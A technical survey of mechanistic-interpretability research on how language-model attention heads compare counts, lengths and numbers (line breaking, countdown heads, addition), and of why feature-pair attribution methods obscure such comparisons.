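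The test in Qwen also required less precision than line breaking. The two-digit numbers always differed by at least ten, so the model never had to distinguish 42 from 43, and a coarse position along a straight direction was enough. The task also needs only a threshold, because the answer depends only on which number is larger. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to ordered quantities and to finding the maximum, and they expect that tasks such as addition may use more of the curve.

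Some of the directions were found by searching for edits that change the output, a method that can find shortcuts the model doesn't normally take. This is less of a worry because particular heads and neurons have matching roles. The experiments mostly show that the directions are enough to change the answer, not that the model has no other way to reach it.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds a small model, Pythia-160M, in which number comparison depends on five attention heads and an MLP component that also supports subject-verb agreement. In GPT-2 small, the same method identifies mainly two heads. The paper's ablations show that these heads matter, but not whether they do the comparing, because a head that copies a number can matter just as much. For number comparison, the later studies are largely consistent with the division of labour found in 2023, and MLPs do the comparing wherever researchers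 have traced it in detail.

### Addition on a clock

Addition can involve curves and rotations without a comparing head. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds two numbers by what researchers call the Clock algorithm. It treats the angles on the two numbers' helices like the positions of clock hands, and combines them to get the angles of the sum. For one frequency, the calculation would use the identity

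$$\cos\omega(a+b) = \cos\omega a\,\cos\omega b - \sin\omega a\,\sin\omega b$$

and a similar one for the sine. An attention score also adds up products of sines and cosines, and with a plus sign in place of the minus it depends on the difference $a - b$. But the score is a single number that only controls how much the head copies. To add, the model has to write a new point on the helix, the one for $a + b$, into the residual stream.

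Of GPT-J's twenty most important attention heads for this task, eleven carry the two numbers to the last token, five help turn the sum into an output, and four do some of both. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the angles combine, so the identity above remains a hypothesis about how the MLPs combine them.

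The helix also works for subtraction. When the model had to subtract 23 from a number, patching in the helix fit raised the correct answer's logit by 7.05, compared with 7.45 for the full activation. The model still outputs the result as a number. Addition meets the conditions that the quantities be ordered and represented on curves, but the study gives no evidence that a QK matrix aligns the two helices or that attention depends on their difference.

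### Telling the mechanisms apart

Setting the count and the width independently in an experiment would distinguish most of these mechanisms in line breaking. The table below shows the attention to the previous newline expected under each mechanism, for tokens averaging 4.5 characters. "Lower" marks cases near a peak, where a real head would still respond somewhat.

| Mechanism | Count 42, width 49 | Count 92, width 99 | Count 99, width 99 | Count 42, width 99 |
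|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curve alignment with an offset of 7 | high | high | lower | low |
| Match between equal values | lower | lower | high | low |
| Copying, whatever the values | high | high | high | high |
| Rotary head set to nine tokens back | high | low | low | high |
| Head that reads a difference computed earlier | high | high | lower | low |

The top and bottom rows are identical, so attention alone can't show where the comparison takes place. Qwen contains a real example of a head that uses the result of a comparison MLPs have already made. When Hindupur and colleagues gave the model three numbers, it marked at the second and third positions whether the number there was the largest so far. At the end of the prompt, the head attended to the largest number.

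To rule this out for a boundary head, a researcher could edit the count only in the input to the head's query and leave any estimate of the characters remaining unchanged. The head's attention should shift if it aligns the two curves, but not if it reads an earlier result. Kamath and colleagues' edits to the concordance heads show that such interventions are feasible in Haiku.

It also matters to test the full range of values, because a rule inferred from a few examples may not hold for all of them. Luger and colleagues found that one of the heads that measure line width in Haiku also links the parts of split words and split years, such as "1" and "776". Its attention patterns and features suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

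## How often the pattern has been found

Attention heads in two models come close to meeting all four conditions for curve alignment. These are the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the countdown heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The evidence from Haiku is the strongest, because Gurnee and colleagues found the alignment in the heads' weights, measured attention that fits it, and saw similar groups of heads in several layers. Heads that shift token positions apply the same algebra to a simpler quantity. Many other quantities lie on curves that a head could align, but most of the studies describing those curves did not test any heads.

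### Countdown heads in Llama

Dunefsky and colleagues began with a task unrelated to line breaks, asking the model to write a sentence of a given length ending in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost all the sentences had exactly the right length. For 24-word targets, the median error was still less than four words.

The researchers looked for where the model stores the target length by taking activations from a prompt with a short target and inserting them into a prompt with a longer one, at one token and one layer at a time. If the model then became more likely to end its sentence early, the inserted activations carried the length. From about layer 4, the length was available at the token "-word", which follows the number. After layer 18, replacing the activations at that token had almost no effect, so heads in layer 18 had presumably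 already read the length. Only three heads in that layer copied a noticeable amount from the token. One copied the most early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third right at the end, and their combined output was largest just before the target.

This measurement pools sentences of all lengths on one scale, the fraction of the sentence completed, so it can't distinguish a head that peaks a fixed number of words before the end from one that peaks at a fixed fraction of the sentence. A head that peaks three words before the end would peak at 70% of a ten-word sentence and 85% of a twenty-word one. A head that always peaks at 80% would peak two words before the end of the first sentence and four words before the end of the second.

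The keys and queries from random strings, described earlier, are better evidence. For two of the three heads, the key for a given length best matches the query from about the same position, so their offset is close to zero. The third head pairs each position with a somewhat greater length, which fits its earlier response. The similarities also show the ringing seen in Haiku.

All three heads use the same keys, because Llama uses grouped-query attention, in which eight heads have separate query weights but share one set of key weights. Any difference between the offsets must come from the query weights, which place the current position at slightly different points relative to the same curve of lengths.

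Several tasks also share that curve. The researchers compared the keys at "-word" with those at the ends of random strings and DNA sequences. For each length in one task, they found the best-matching length in another, and the two were nearly proportional (r² between 0.93 and 0.97). It makes sense that the lengths are proportional rather than equal, because the tasks use different units of length.

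Dunefsky and colleagues then searched 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large text collection, and 5,000 chat conversations for places where the output of layer 18's attention resembled its output near the end of a planned sentence. A few heads may support many behaviours, since the matches included the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, SHA-256 hashes (always 64 characters long), runs of coin tosses, haikus, and table cells padded to a common width.

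However, the search doesn't show how often the pattern occurs, because the researchers chose the threshold by judgement, had a language model label the matches, and picked out the interesting ones by hand. Their probe also reads the output of the whole attention layer, so a match doesn't show that the three heads compared two lengths at that point. They examined the geometry only in the string experiments, which the DNA examples had inspired.

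### Line breaking in open models

The countdown heads are the closest thing to an open-model replication of the boundary heads, though not an independent one. No published study appears to repeat the boundary-head measurements on line-wrapped text in an open model. Gurnee and colleagues shared attribution graphs of a line-breaking prompt for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, but did not analyse those models' heads.

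The broadest study of the task outside Haiku is T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from researchers at a technology company. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked how often a model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a newline. They also trained linear probes for the character count at every layer, and applied principal component analysis to the average activations at the best one:

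| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe R² | Layer | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | – | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |

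The largest GPT-2 model reaches only 19.7%, far below the much smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech concludes that the training data matter more than size alone, which is plausible because the skill depends on having seen fixed-width text. The accuracy figure counts only the positions where a line should end, so a model that predicted a newline after every token would score 100%.

The table also shows that a readable count is not enough for good line breaking. The probe works slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model's newline accuracy is little more than half as high. The smaller model might represent the line width badly, fail to compare the width with the count, or mispredict the next word. Conversely, the count in Gemma-3-4B is hard to read with a linear probe, although every Gemma-3 model in the study gets at least 63.9% of the newlines right. The curve that represents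 the count may bend too much for a linear fit, or the count may be clearer in a form that the probe doesn't capture.

In every model except GPT-2, three components account for 94–98% of the variance among the averages, and the averages follow a smooth curve in the space of those components. T-Tech also found dictionary features that respond to a limited range of counts, like those in Haiku. For example, one feature in Llama peaks near 62 characters and one in Gemma-2-9B near 69. Suitable curves therefore seem common among models that can break lines.

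All the lines have the same limit, so the character count almost completely determines the characters remaining. The feature that peaks at 62 could equally be responding to about 88 characters remaining. With only one limit, the study also can't show how a model represents different widths or whether a head compares width with count, and T-Tech did not examine attention heads.

Two of its geometric findings also say less than they seem to. In the plane of the first two components, the path's fitted period is about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, which T-Tech relates to the line length of 150. But smooth curves over an interval often make most of a turn, however long the interval is. The curve

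$$\big(\cos(\pi p/L),\ \cos(2\pi p/L)\big)$$

turns through 270 degrees as $p$ goes from 0 to $L$, for any $L$. A test at other widths would show whether the match means anything. T-Tech also reports that the path runs clockwise in some models and anticlockwise in others, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one sign reverses the direction.

All of T-Tech's evidence is correlational. Todd and colleagues' deletion experiment adds causal evidence for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, but it also concerns the count rather than a head that compares two quantities.

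### Heads that shift token positions

GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each token position to its input. Adam Yedidia described these vectors in two 2023 posts, *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* and *The positional embedding matrix and previous-token heads*. Gurnee and colleagues cite the posts for one of the earliest observations of a rippled helix with ringing. A previous-token head attends to the token before the current one. If it uses the position vectors to do this, its QK matrix must match position $i$ with position $i-1$, which it can do on a suitable helix by sliding the curve back one position.

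Attending to the previous token takes the same algebra as the boundary head, with an offset of −1, except that one curve slides along itself instead of onto a second curve. A previous-token head can meet all four conditions, since positions are ordered quantities at different tokens, but it needs much finer resolution than a boundary head. If GPT-2's 1,024 positions are spread around a single circle, neighbouring positions have a cosine similarity of 0.99998. The head would have to multiply its scores by about 53,000 to give the right token 2.7 times as much attention as its neighbour. A factor of 13 is enough with a wave that repeats every 16 positions, but the head then needs slower waves to tell one repetition from the next. A slow helix in a three-dimensional plot is therefore not enough to explain a previous-token head.

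Musat and colleagues include the position shifts described earlier, $M^j$, among the basic operations of attention in their theory. They consider tasks in which a model predicts the next token from short blocks of tokens spread through its context, such as pairs it has to recall. If the longest block has $b$ tokens, a head in the theory can compare positions directly or through a shift of 1 to $b-1$ places. They prove that if a model's weights start out as combinations of these operations and a few others, training keeps them that way. They don't prove that training from other starting points leads to such combinations, though their experiments suggest it does.

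This makes position-shifting heads likely in small models with suitable position vectors. It is weaker evidence about current models, many of which use rotary embeddings and can get a shift from the architecture without aligning any curve. The frequency also depends on the quantity being compared. GPT-2, for example, has a position helix but does badly at line breaking, so it may align curves for token positions but not for character counts.

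### Curves without a comparing head

Gurnee and colleagues also found curves in Haiku for the row and column numbers of Markdown tables. The probe directions show ringing, and in three dimensions the curves resemble the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues found similar shapes for colours ordered by hue, dates of the year and years of the 20th century. The average vectors for tokens of 1 to 14 characters form a rough circle even in Haiku's embedding matrix, before any attention head has acted.

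An attention head could use the table curves to find the cell one row up in the same column, which helps predict the current cell. The offset would be zero between columns and one between rows. But Gurnee and colleagues report no test of this, and a model could also match columns with a separate feature for each one.

Haiku can also compare lengths when asked which of two pieces of text is shorter, but inserting "@@", the marker that disturbed its line breaking, can mislead it. This suggests the answer depends on similar counting heads, though it doesn't show which component compares the two lengths.

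Finding a curve is weak evidence that a head aligns curves, because curves also arise where no head compares anything. Karkada and colleagues derived curves for months and years in word embeddings, which come from models without attention heads. Numbers lie on a curve in Qwen, but Hindupur and colleagues found that the model compares them using straight directions and MLP neurons. They suggest that a curve may reflect the training data while a particular computation uses only a simpler structure within it. Researchers therefore need to test each curve separately to learn whether a head uses it, and for what.

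### Why these cases don't give a frequency

Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers with 64 attention heads each, or 5,120 heads in total. Dunefsky and colleagues found three countdown heads in layer 18. If every layer had the same share, the model would have 240. But they looked in layer 18 because their patching experiment had shown that heads there read the target length, so the layer is not a random sample and the total number of countdown heads is unknown.

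The choice of quantities is just as selective, because researchers can only probe for those they think of. Gurnee and colleagues say that their geometric approach works well for known continuous variables but becomes difficult for concepts that are harder to parametrise. They also recommend studying tasks that models perform consistently well, because the mechanisms are likely to be clearer. This is sensible advice for finding a mechanism, but it makes the cases found this way unrepresentative.

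All the positive cases so far involve length or position in a text. In line breaking and in the countdown tasks, the model benefits from a signal shortly before a running count reaches a remembered target. Choosing the larger of two numbers needs no such signal. Curve alignment may therefore be common for running counts and rare for other comparisons, but two models are too few to tell.

A head's job in one task may also be only part of what it does. For example, the head in Haiku that measures line width also links the parts of split years and split words. These three behaviours covered most of the examples that Luger and colleagues saw in ordinary text.

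The researchers checked whether the behaviours also differ inside the head. They took the token pairs with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis separately to their queries, keys and outputs. All three sets separated into clusters that matched the behaviours, so the head is unlikely to be doing one general job that only looks like three. Luger and colleagues regard the clusters as a hint rather than proof, since directions with high variance need not affect the attention score. A stronger test would be to replace the head with three simpler heads and check that together they reproduce its output.

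The researchers found this boundary head without much searching and expect there to be more like it. A boundary head could also do unrelated work on text without fixed-width lines, in which case the name describes only one of its behaviours.

### What a census would have to measure

A census of the pattern would need to examine every head in a model, or a random sample of heads, using a list of quantities fixed in advance. The list should include lengths and positions, as well as quantities for which alignment seems unlikely, such as prices or ages. Methods that find the subspaces a head aligns without a quantity being specified first could add cases researchers would not have thought of.

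For each head and pair of quantities, the basic measurement is the average attention score $s(i,k)$ when the query's token has the value $i$ and the key's token has the value $k$. The two values must vary independently. Let $g(m)$ be the average score over all pairs with $k-i=m$. The share of the variation that the difference accounts for is then

$$F=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big[g(k-i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}\big[s(i,k)\big]}$$

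If the score depends only on the difference, $F$ is 1, but a high $F$ is not enough to establish the pattern. Suppose a head ignores the count and its score rises in proportion to the line width. If both quantities are spread evenly over the same range, $F$ is still 0.5, because lines with many characters remaining also tend to be wide. The census should therefore also measure how much of the variation each quantity explains alone. In this example, width explains all of it. The straight-line score $i-k$ also has an $F$ of 1, so $g$ must also peak at an intermediate difference and fall on both sides.

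Researchers would also need the controls described earlier. They would use tokens of varied length to rule out rotary heads, and edit only the head's query to rule out heads that read an earlier comparison.

A census would also have to cover rare text. Luger and colleagues studied another head that Anthropic researchers had first found through multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions, probably because such questions are rare in the data. A census based on each head's strongest examples could miss line breaking for the same reason. Simple scores can also miss variants. The usual score for induction heads detects heads that match literal repetition but not those that match related words or sounds.

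Testing 5,120 heads on 20 pairs of quantities would take 102,400 tests, so a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 spurious cases. Researchers would need to retest the candidates on new text and repeat the original tests with shuffled quantities to estimate how many cases to expect by chance.

Part of this may already be possible for small models whose position vectors are known. Musat and colleagues propose using their set of basic operations to automatically detect which circuits a trained model has learned. Large models have no such complete set, and their curves must first be estimated from activations.

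The result would also depend on whether we count whole heads or behaviours. Counting behaviours would include each of the line-width head's three jobs, but neither count measures how much a model relies on the mechanism. For example, three countdown heads make up less than 0.1% of Llama's heads, even if they help with every hash, haiku and padded table the model writes.

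## Why a list of feature pairs hides the comparison

Gurnee and colleagues found Haiku's boundary heads by looking at how individual features interact. Researchers most often report such interactions as a list of feature pairs for one prompt. For the boundary heads, the list helped the team decide where to look, but they couldn't tell from it that a head compares two lengths at a fixed offset.

### Attribution graphs with frozen attention

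Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They replaced a model's MLPs with a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to reproduce what the MLPs compute. The transcoder's features are the nodes of the graph, and each edge measures how much one feature influences a later one.

To make these influences additive, the researchers recorded the attention weights on the prompt and treated them as constants. Each head then became a fixed linear map that copies information between tokens.

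Treating the attention weight as a constant leaves out the comparison in line breaking, because the character count affects a boundary head's output almost entirely through that weight. The graph can still have an edge from the newline to a feature for the approaching end of the line, but the count has almost no influence through this head.

Kamath and colleagues describe the same problem in a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph had an edge from the "B" of the correct option to the answer "B", but it did not show why the model attended to that option rather than the others. They acknowledge that such gaps made the graphs useless for many prompts.

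The early graphs also added up the effects of all heads. To separate them, Kamath and colleagues trained a dictionary on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Longer edges combine too many paths. With 20 heads per layer, there are 21⁵ (about four million) paths across five layers, because at each layer information can pass through any one head or stay in the residual stream. The drawback is that the edges through MLPs are no longer linear, and may describe the model's behaviour only very close to the prompt under study.

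### The attention score as a sum over feature pairs

Knowing which head carries an edge still doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. For that, Kamath and colleagues use QK attribution. Let $x$ be the residual-stream vector at the current token and $y$ the one at the earlier token. The dictionary writes each as a sum of features $f$, plus a constant bias $b$ and an error:

$$x = \sum_m a_m f_m + b + e, \qquad y = \sum_n c_n f_n + b + e'$$

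Here $a_m$ and $c_n$ are the strengths of the features at the two tokens. Because the attention score is linear in each vector, we can multiply out the sums:

$$x^{\top} W_{QK}\, y = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, c_n\, \big(f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n\big) + R$$

$R$ contains all the products that involve a bias or an error. Each remaining term pairs one feature at the current token with one at the earlier token. The researchers sort these terms by size and read the descriptions of the features in the largest ones. If the model normalises its activations before they reach the head, the researchers first replace that step with a linear approximation. Rotary position embeddings also require an adjustment.

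With $R$ included, the sum equals the score, apart from the approximation for normalisation. The feature pairs alone can miss part of the score, because errors on the two sides compound. If the features supply 90% of what the head reads at each token, the pairs account for only about 81% of the score.

The method works well when one pair of features captures what the head does. In the multiple-choice question, a key-side feature for a correct answer interacted with a query-side feature for having to answer a multiple-choice question. The query-side bias also favoured correct answers, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature on the right option and injected it into a wrong one, the model's answer changed.

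### A small matrix with an offset

A comparison at an offset involves many feature pairs. Suppose a dictionary has 16 count features, centred at 0, 10, 20, ..., 150, and 16 width features with the same centres. Each feature's strength falls from 1 at its centre to 0 ten characters away, and at a distance of $t$ characters it is the cosine of $9t$ degrees. Two neighbouring features are therefore active between centres, as in Haiku. At a count of 42, the feature for 40 has a strength of 0.95 and the feature for 50 has a strength of 0.31.

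For each pair, the interaction $M_{mn} = f_m^{\top} W_{QK} f_n$ is the contribution to the score when both features have strength 1. Suppose it is 10 if the width feature's centre is ten characters above the count feature's, and zero otherwise. Part of the matrix then looks like this:

| | Width 20 | Width 30 | Width 40 | Width 50 | Width 60 | Width 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
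| Count 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Count 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Count 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Count 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The large entries form a band one step above the diagonal. When the width is ten characters more than the count, the active width features have the same strengths as the count features ten characters below them. The score is then 10 times the sum of a squared cosine and a squared sine, which is 10 at every count up to 140. Any other difference gives a lower score, so this head has an offset of ten characters.

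In a real matrix, an offset of seven would put weight on two neighbouring diagonals. The band would also be wider, with fainter stripes beside it, because the directions of Haiku's count features overlap and ring.

QK attribution shows only the pairs that are active on the prompt. For four prompts, the non-zero terms are:

| Count | Width | Pairs of count and width features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
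| 42 | 52 | 40 with 50: 9.0; 50 with 60: 1.0 | 10 |
| 47 | 57 | 40 with 50: 2.1; 50 with 60: 7.9 | 10 |
| 92 | 102 | 90 with 100: 9.0; 100 with 110: 1.0 | 10 |
| 42 | 102 | none | 0 |

In the top three rows, the difference and the score are both always 10, but the lists change. Increasing the count and width by 5 characters each reverses the order of the two pairs. Increasing them by 50 replaces both pairs, so the first and third lists have no pair in common.

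The first list could also come from a head that compares nothing. If the matrix had just two large entries, 40 with 50 and 50 with 60, the list for a count of 42 and a width of 52 would be the same. That head would respond to only one line length.

A list like this resembles one from an induction head. When Haiku completes "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", Kamath and colleagues found that the head matches on "Mary" and also has an interaction between features for the names of aunts and uncles at both tokens. The cross terms are weak, so the head makes two independent matches. In the small matrix, the pairs 40 with 50 and 50 with 60 also have no cross terms, but they are neighbouring points on one band rather than independent matches.

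Each prompt activates at most four of the 256 possible pairs. Eight well-chosen prompts would be enough to show the whole band, and 64 to show every entry, including the zeros that rule out other explanations. But a researcher would choose those prompts only after suspecting that the head compares a count with a width.

The order of the entries also matters, because the offset is a property of the whole matrix with its rows and columns sorted by length. If we shuffled the labels of the width features, each row would still have at most one large entry, and the terms on each prompt's list would be the same size as before, but we would no longer see the offset.

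Luger and colleagues had a related problem with the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions. In ordinary text, this head also helps the model classify sentiment and follow a dialogue. In each case, the list of feature pairs generally shows the head attending to content that the model has marked as relevant, but the features don't overlap between cases. The lists alone therefore couldn't show whether the head has one behaviour or several.

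The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up pointing in a similar direction. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, which had been nearly perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. Their best guess is that the head does one general job, although they checked only a handful of examples.

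### Constant terms, competing tokens and vague labels

The largest term on a list can be irrelevant to the comparison. Suppose the query-side bias interacts with a newline feature and adds 12 to the score of every newline, whatever the count. If the count matches the width, the pairs from the small matrix together add another 10. The constant 12 comes first on the list, although only the smaller terms vary with the number of characters remaining.

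The newline's list also leaves out the tokens that compete with it for attention. With a score of 22, the newline gets nearly all the attention if its strongest competitor scores 18 and almost none if that competitor scores 30, but its list is the same in both cases.

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They can compute the terms, including the negative ones, for every earlier token, but they have to look for the important competition by hand. Luger and colleagues give the example of a head that attends to one kind of token if it is present and to another kind otherwise. The head only has to score the first kind higher, and studying one pair of tokens at a time wouldn't reveal the rule. The attribution method in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this competition, but it still traces one prompt at a time.

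Even the sign of a term can mislead. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, computed the interactions between features from the weights of three open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average interactions were negative in almost every layer. A negative term can still favour a token, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. For example, a term of −2 favours a token if its competitors have −5.

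The feature descriptions add to the confusion. In Haiku, the strongest pair for the boundary head combined a query feature for a count of 35 to 50 with a key feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters. Taken literally, these ranges allow the width minus the count to be anything from −10 (40 − 50) to 25 (60 − 35). The midpoints are 7.5 characters apart, which fits a head that detects the approaching end of a line. But this pair alone would fit almost as well with a head that looks for lines of similar length.

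The first labels were less precise. Gurnee and colleagues saw dozens of features that seemed to be vaguely about newlines and wrapped text, and reading the examples that activated them didn't show how they differed. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on synthetic text with known line widths.

### What the full matrix contains

These problems concern the list for a single prompt. Anyone with access to the weights can calculate $M_{mn}$ for pairs that are never active together on any available prompt. If the features reconstruct the count and width curves well, the score for a count $i$ and a width $k$ is approximately

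$$s(i,k) \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m(i)\, M_{mn}\, c_n(k)$$

where $a_m(i)$ and $c_n(k)$ are now the strengths of the features at that count and that width. In the small example, 256 interactions and the features' response curves determine the scores for all 22,500 pairs of lengths from 1 to 150. Nothing about the offset is missing.

Gurnee and colleagues call this relationship feature-manifold duality. We can describe the count either by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position along a curve. We can also describe what the head does either as a table of interactions between features, called virtual weights, or as a linear map that twists one curve to line up with the other. The feature and curve descriptions agree, except for what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

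The relevant part of the table is hard to find. A dictionary with ten million features, like the one for Haiku, has 10¹⁴ ordered pairs for each head. To see the band, a researcher must pick out the count features and the width features, then sort both sets by length.

Automatic summaries of the table don't do this. Liu and Deng apply a softmax to each row, as if every feature were a separate token, and call a feature a query specialist if its ten strongest partners get more than 95% of the attention. A count feature could easily meet this criterion, but it would also meet it if the head matched counts with widths in a random order, because the criterion doesn't depend on which lengths the partners represent.

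Their experiments support the use of individual features. They deleted query specialists on the prompts that activated them most strongly and measured how much the next layer's attention changed. The median effect was between 43 and 2,161 times that of deleting a comparable feature, depending on the model and layer. Feature interactions are therefore very informative about what affects attention in a particular context. But in the small example, deleting the count feature for 40 would lower the score from 10 to about 1 at a count of 42 and have no effect at 92. Tests like this can confirm each entry in the band, but they don't show that the entries form a band.

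The best argument for using features is that the researchers discovered the boundary heads with them, after failing with only probes and patching. They had made that first attempt partly to test whether they needed features at all.

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt then showed several edges from the previous newline to features that predict a new one. QK attribution for those edges ranked the pair of count and width features highest. The researchers also noticed that several count features were often active at once, with different strengths, which suggested that each feature covered part of a curve. That led them to find the families of features for count, width and characters remaining, and then the curves and the boundary heads.

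The researchers learned from a list of feature pairs which quantities to measure, at which tokens and in which heads, but they needed the synthetic text and the transformed probes to establish that the same relation holds across widths.

### How dictionaries divide a curve

Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku's count features have similar ranges in all three dictionaries they compared, so they call this way of dividing the curve canonical. A researcher using another of these dictionaries would probably find much the same band. The table of interactions would be less useful if every dictionary divided the count differently.

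Some features cover the same counts and differ only in how they respond to line width, which makes the lists of pairs harder to read. If three such features are active together and share a contribution of 9 equally, each supplies only 3 and ranks below a constant term of 4. If a different feature is active at each line width, the same count gives different pairs in different documents. A feature that responds near the end of the line could also reflect a comparison that earlier heads have already made. Listing it as an input to a boundary head would then partly explain the comparison by its own result.

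Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a possible problem that is more serious. Training rewards a dictionary for accurate reconstruction with few active features. If a common quantity lies on a curve, a larger dictionary may keep lowering its loss by dividing that curve more finely instead of finding rarer features. When they trained small dictionaries on points from a circle, the loss kept falling slightly until the circle had dozens of features.

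Their model of this trade-off assumes that the frequency of the $r$-th most common feature of the data is proportional to $r^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ dictionary features reduce the loss on each feature of the data to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features of the data that a dictionary of size $N$ discovers grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

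For $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times as large captures about 5.4 times as many features of the data. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a dictionary of 100 million features on data with one common curve, where every other feature of the data needed only one dictionary feature. In one case with $\beta$ much smaller than $\alpha$, the dictionary captured only three million features of the data, because nearly all its remaining features represented the curve.

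They don't claim that this happens in real models. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the small dictionaries stopped dividing the curve early, which the researchers consider perhaps their most important observation. Gurnee and colleagues respond that the count features in Haiku don't multiply this way, since dictionaries of different sizes have similar ones. The similarity across three dictionaries is good evidence that character counts avoid the problem, but it can't rule out the problem elsewhere.

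With a finer division of one feature per character, a comparing head's strongest pair might be a count of 42 and a width of 52, and readers could work out the difference from the labels alone. But the band would then have 140 entries instead of 15, and each prompt would show an even smaller part of it.

The count features in Haiku may also be unusually orderly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* tested five types of dictionary on quantities such as temperature, colour and years in Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionaries preserved the curves' geometry but spread it over far more features than the number of dimensions required. Many of these features were partly redundant, which the paper calls dilution. With such a dictionary, one point on the count curve could activate many overlapping features, and the list of feature pairs would break up the comparison even further.

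When the quantities were calendar years, most of the dictionaries had some features for the last digit, which were active every ten years, and others for the decade. If a dictionary represented lengths this way, an offset of seven would appear partly as a match between last digits, such as 2 with 9 and 3 with 0. The decade would stay the same for counts ending in 0, 1 or 2 and go up by one for the others. The matrix would have several repeating patterns, and a reader would have to combine them to recover the simple rule that the offset is seven.

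### Missing information and needless complexity

It is easy to confuse the criticism that features omit the mechanism with the criticism that they describe it in needlessly many pieces. For the boundary heads, the evidence supports only the second if we consider the full set of interactions, but the list of feature pairs for a single prompt does omit the offset.

For the head in Haiku that links the two parts of split years, Luger and colleagues found that QK attribution on each example pairs a feature for the particular three-digit ending with a feature for the token "1". These results are correct, but they don't show that the head attends strongly only up to 1986.

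Only 13 of the 1,000 years from 1000 to 1999 are exceptions, so someone who checked 50 years at random would have about an even chance of missing them all. The exceptions may be visible in the full table as weak interactions for the endings 987 to 999, but the researchers don't report that calculation. The example therefore shows that correct explanations of individual prompts don't establish a general rule, but it doesn't show that the features lack the information.

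Gurnee and colleagues call the second problem a complexity tax. A dictionary breaks the model into many small pieces with many interactions between them, so an explanation that stops there is correct but unnecessarily complex. They still regard any true and understandable description of a model's computation as a considerable achievement, and point out that dictionaries can find one automatically.

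If a boundary head compares ten count features with, say, ten width features, a table of their interactions has 100 entries. Six dimensions contain most of the count curve. If the same is true of the width curve, a 6 × 6 matrix, with 36 numbers, is enough to describe how the head compares the two curves. If the curves were exact Fourier codes and the head only rotated one onto the other, the offset alone would be enough. The table hides this simpler description because it lists 100 closely related numbers as if they were unrelated.

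Geometry simplifies the description only if the quantities have an order. For the head that attends to a city outside a given country, a table of countries and cities may already be close to the simplest description, since no single offset relates France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo. Even in line breaking, Gurnee and colleagues found simple geometry only for the lengths, and they used only features to explain how the model predicts "aluminum" as the next word.

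## Methods that show the comparison as a whole

A description of what a boundary head does has to give the subspaces the head reads at each token, the order of the values within them, and the offset at which the values match. Two heads with offsets of zero and seven can read the same subspaces, so the subspaces alone are not enough. We can interpret the offset only if we know which direction represents which length.

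Supervised probes recover both the order and the offset because they assign a direction to every value, but the researcher has to know which variable to look for. Other methods need fewer labels or none, though most of them find subspaces without the offset.

### Contrastive covariance

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026), Lee, Belinkov and colleagues start from a head's own queries and keys, so they don't need to ask whether a probe's direction resembles what the head reads.

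Suppose a head has to find an item that matches the query in both colour and shape. For each query, the researcher picks one key with the same colour ($k^+$) and one with a different colour ($k^-$). Both keys have the same shape, chosen at random. Over many such triples, the researcher averages the products of query and key coordinates and takes the difference:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^+)^{\top}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[q\,(k^-)^{\top}\big]$$

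Each average is a matrix that records how strongly every query coordinate varies with every key coordinate. Shape contributes equally to both averages, so it cancels, and $\Delta C$ contains only the part of the interaction that comes from matching colours. (The paper uses "covariance" loosely, since it doesn't subtract the means.)

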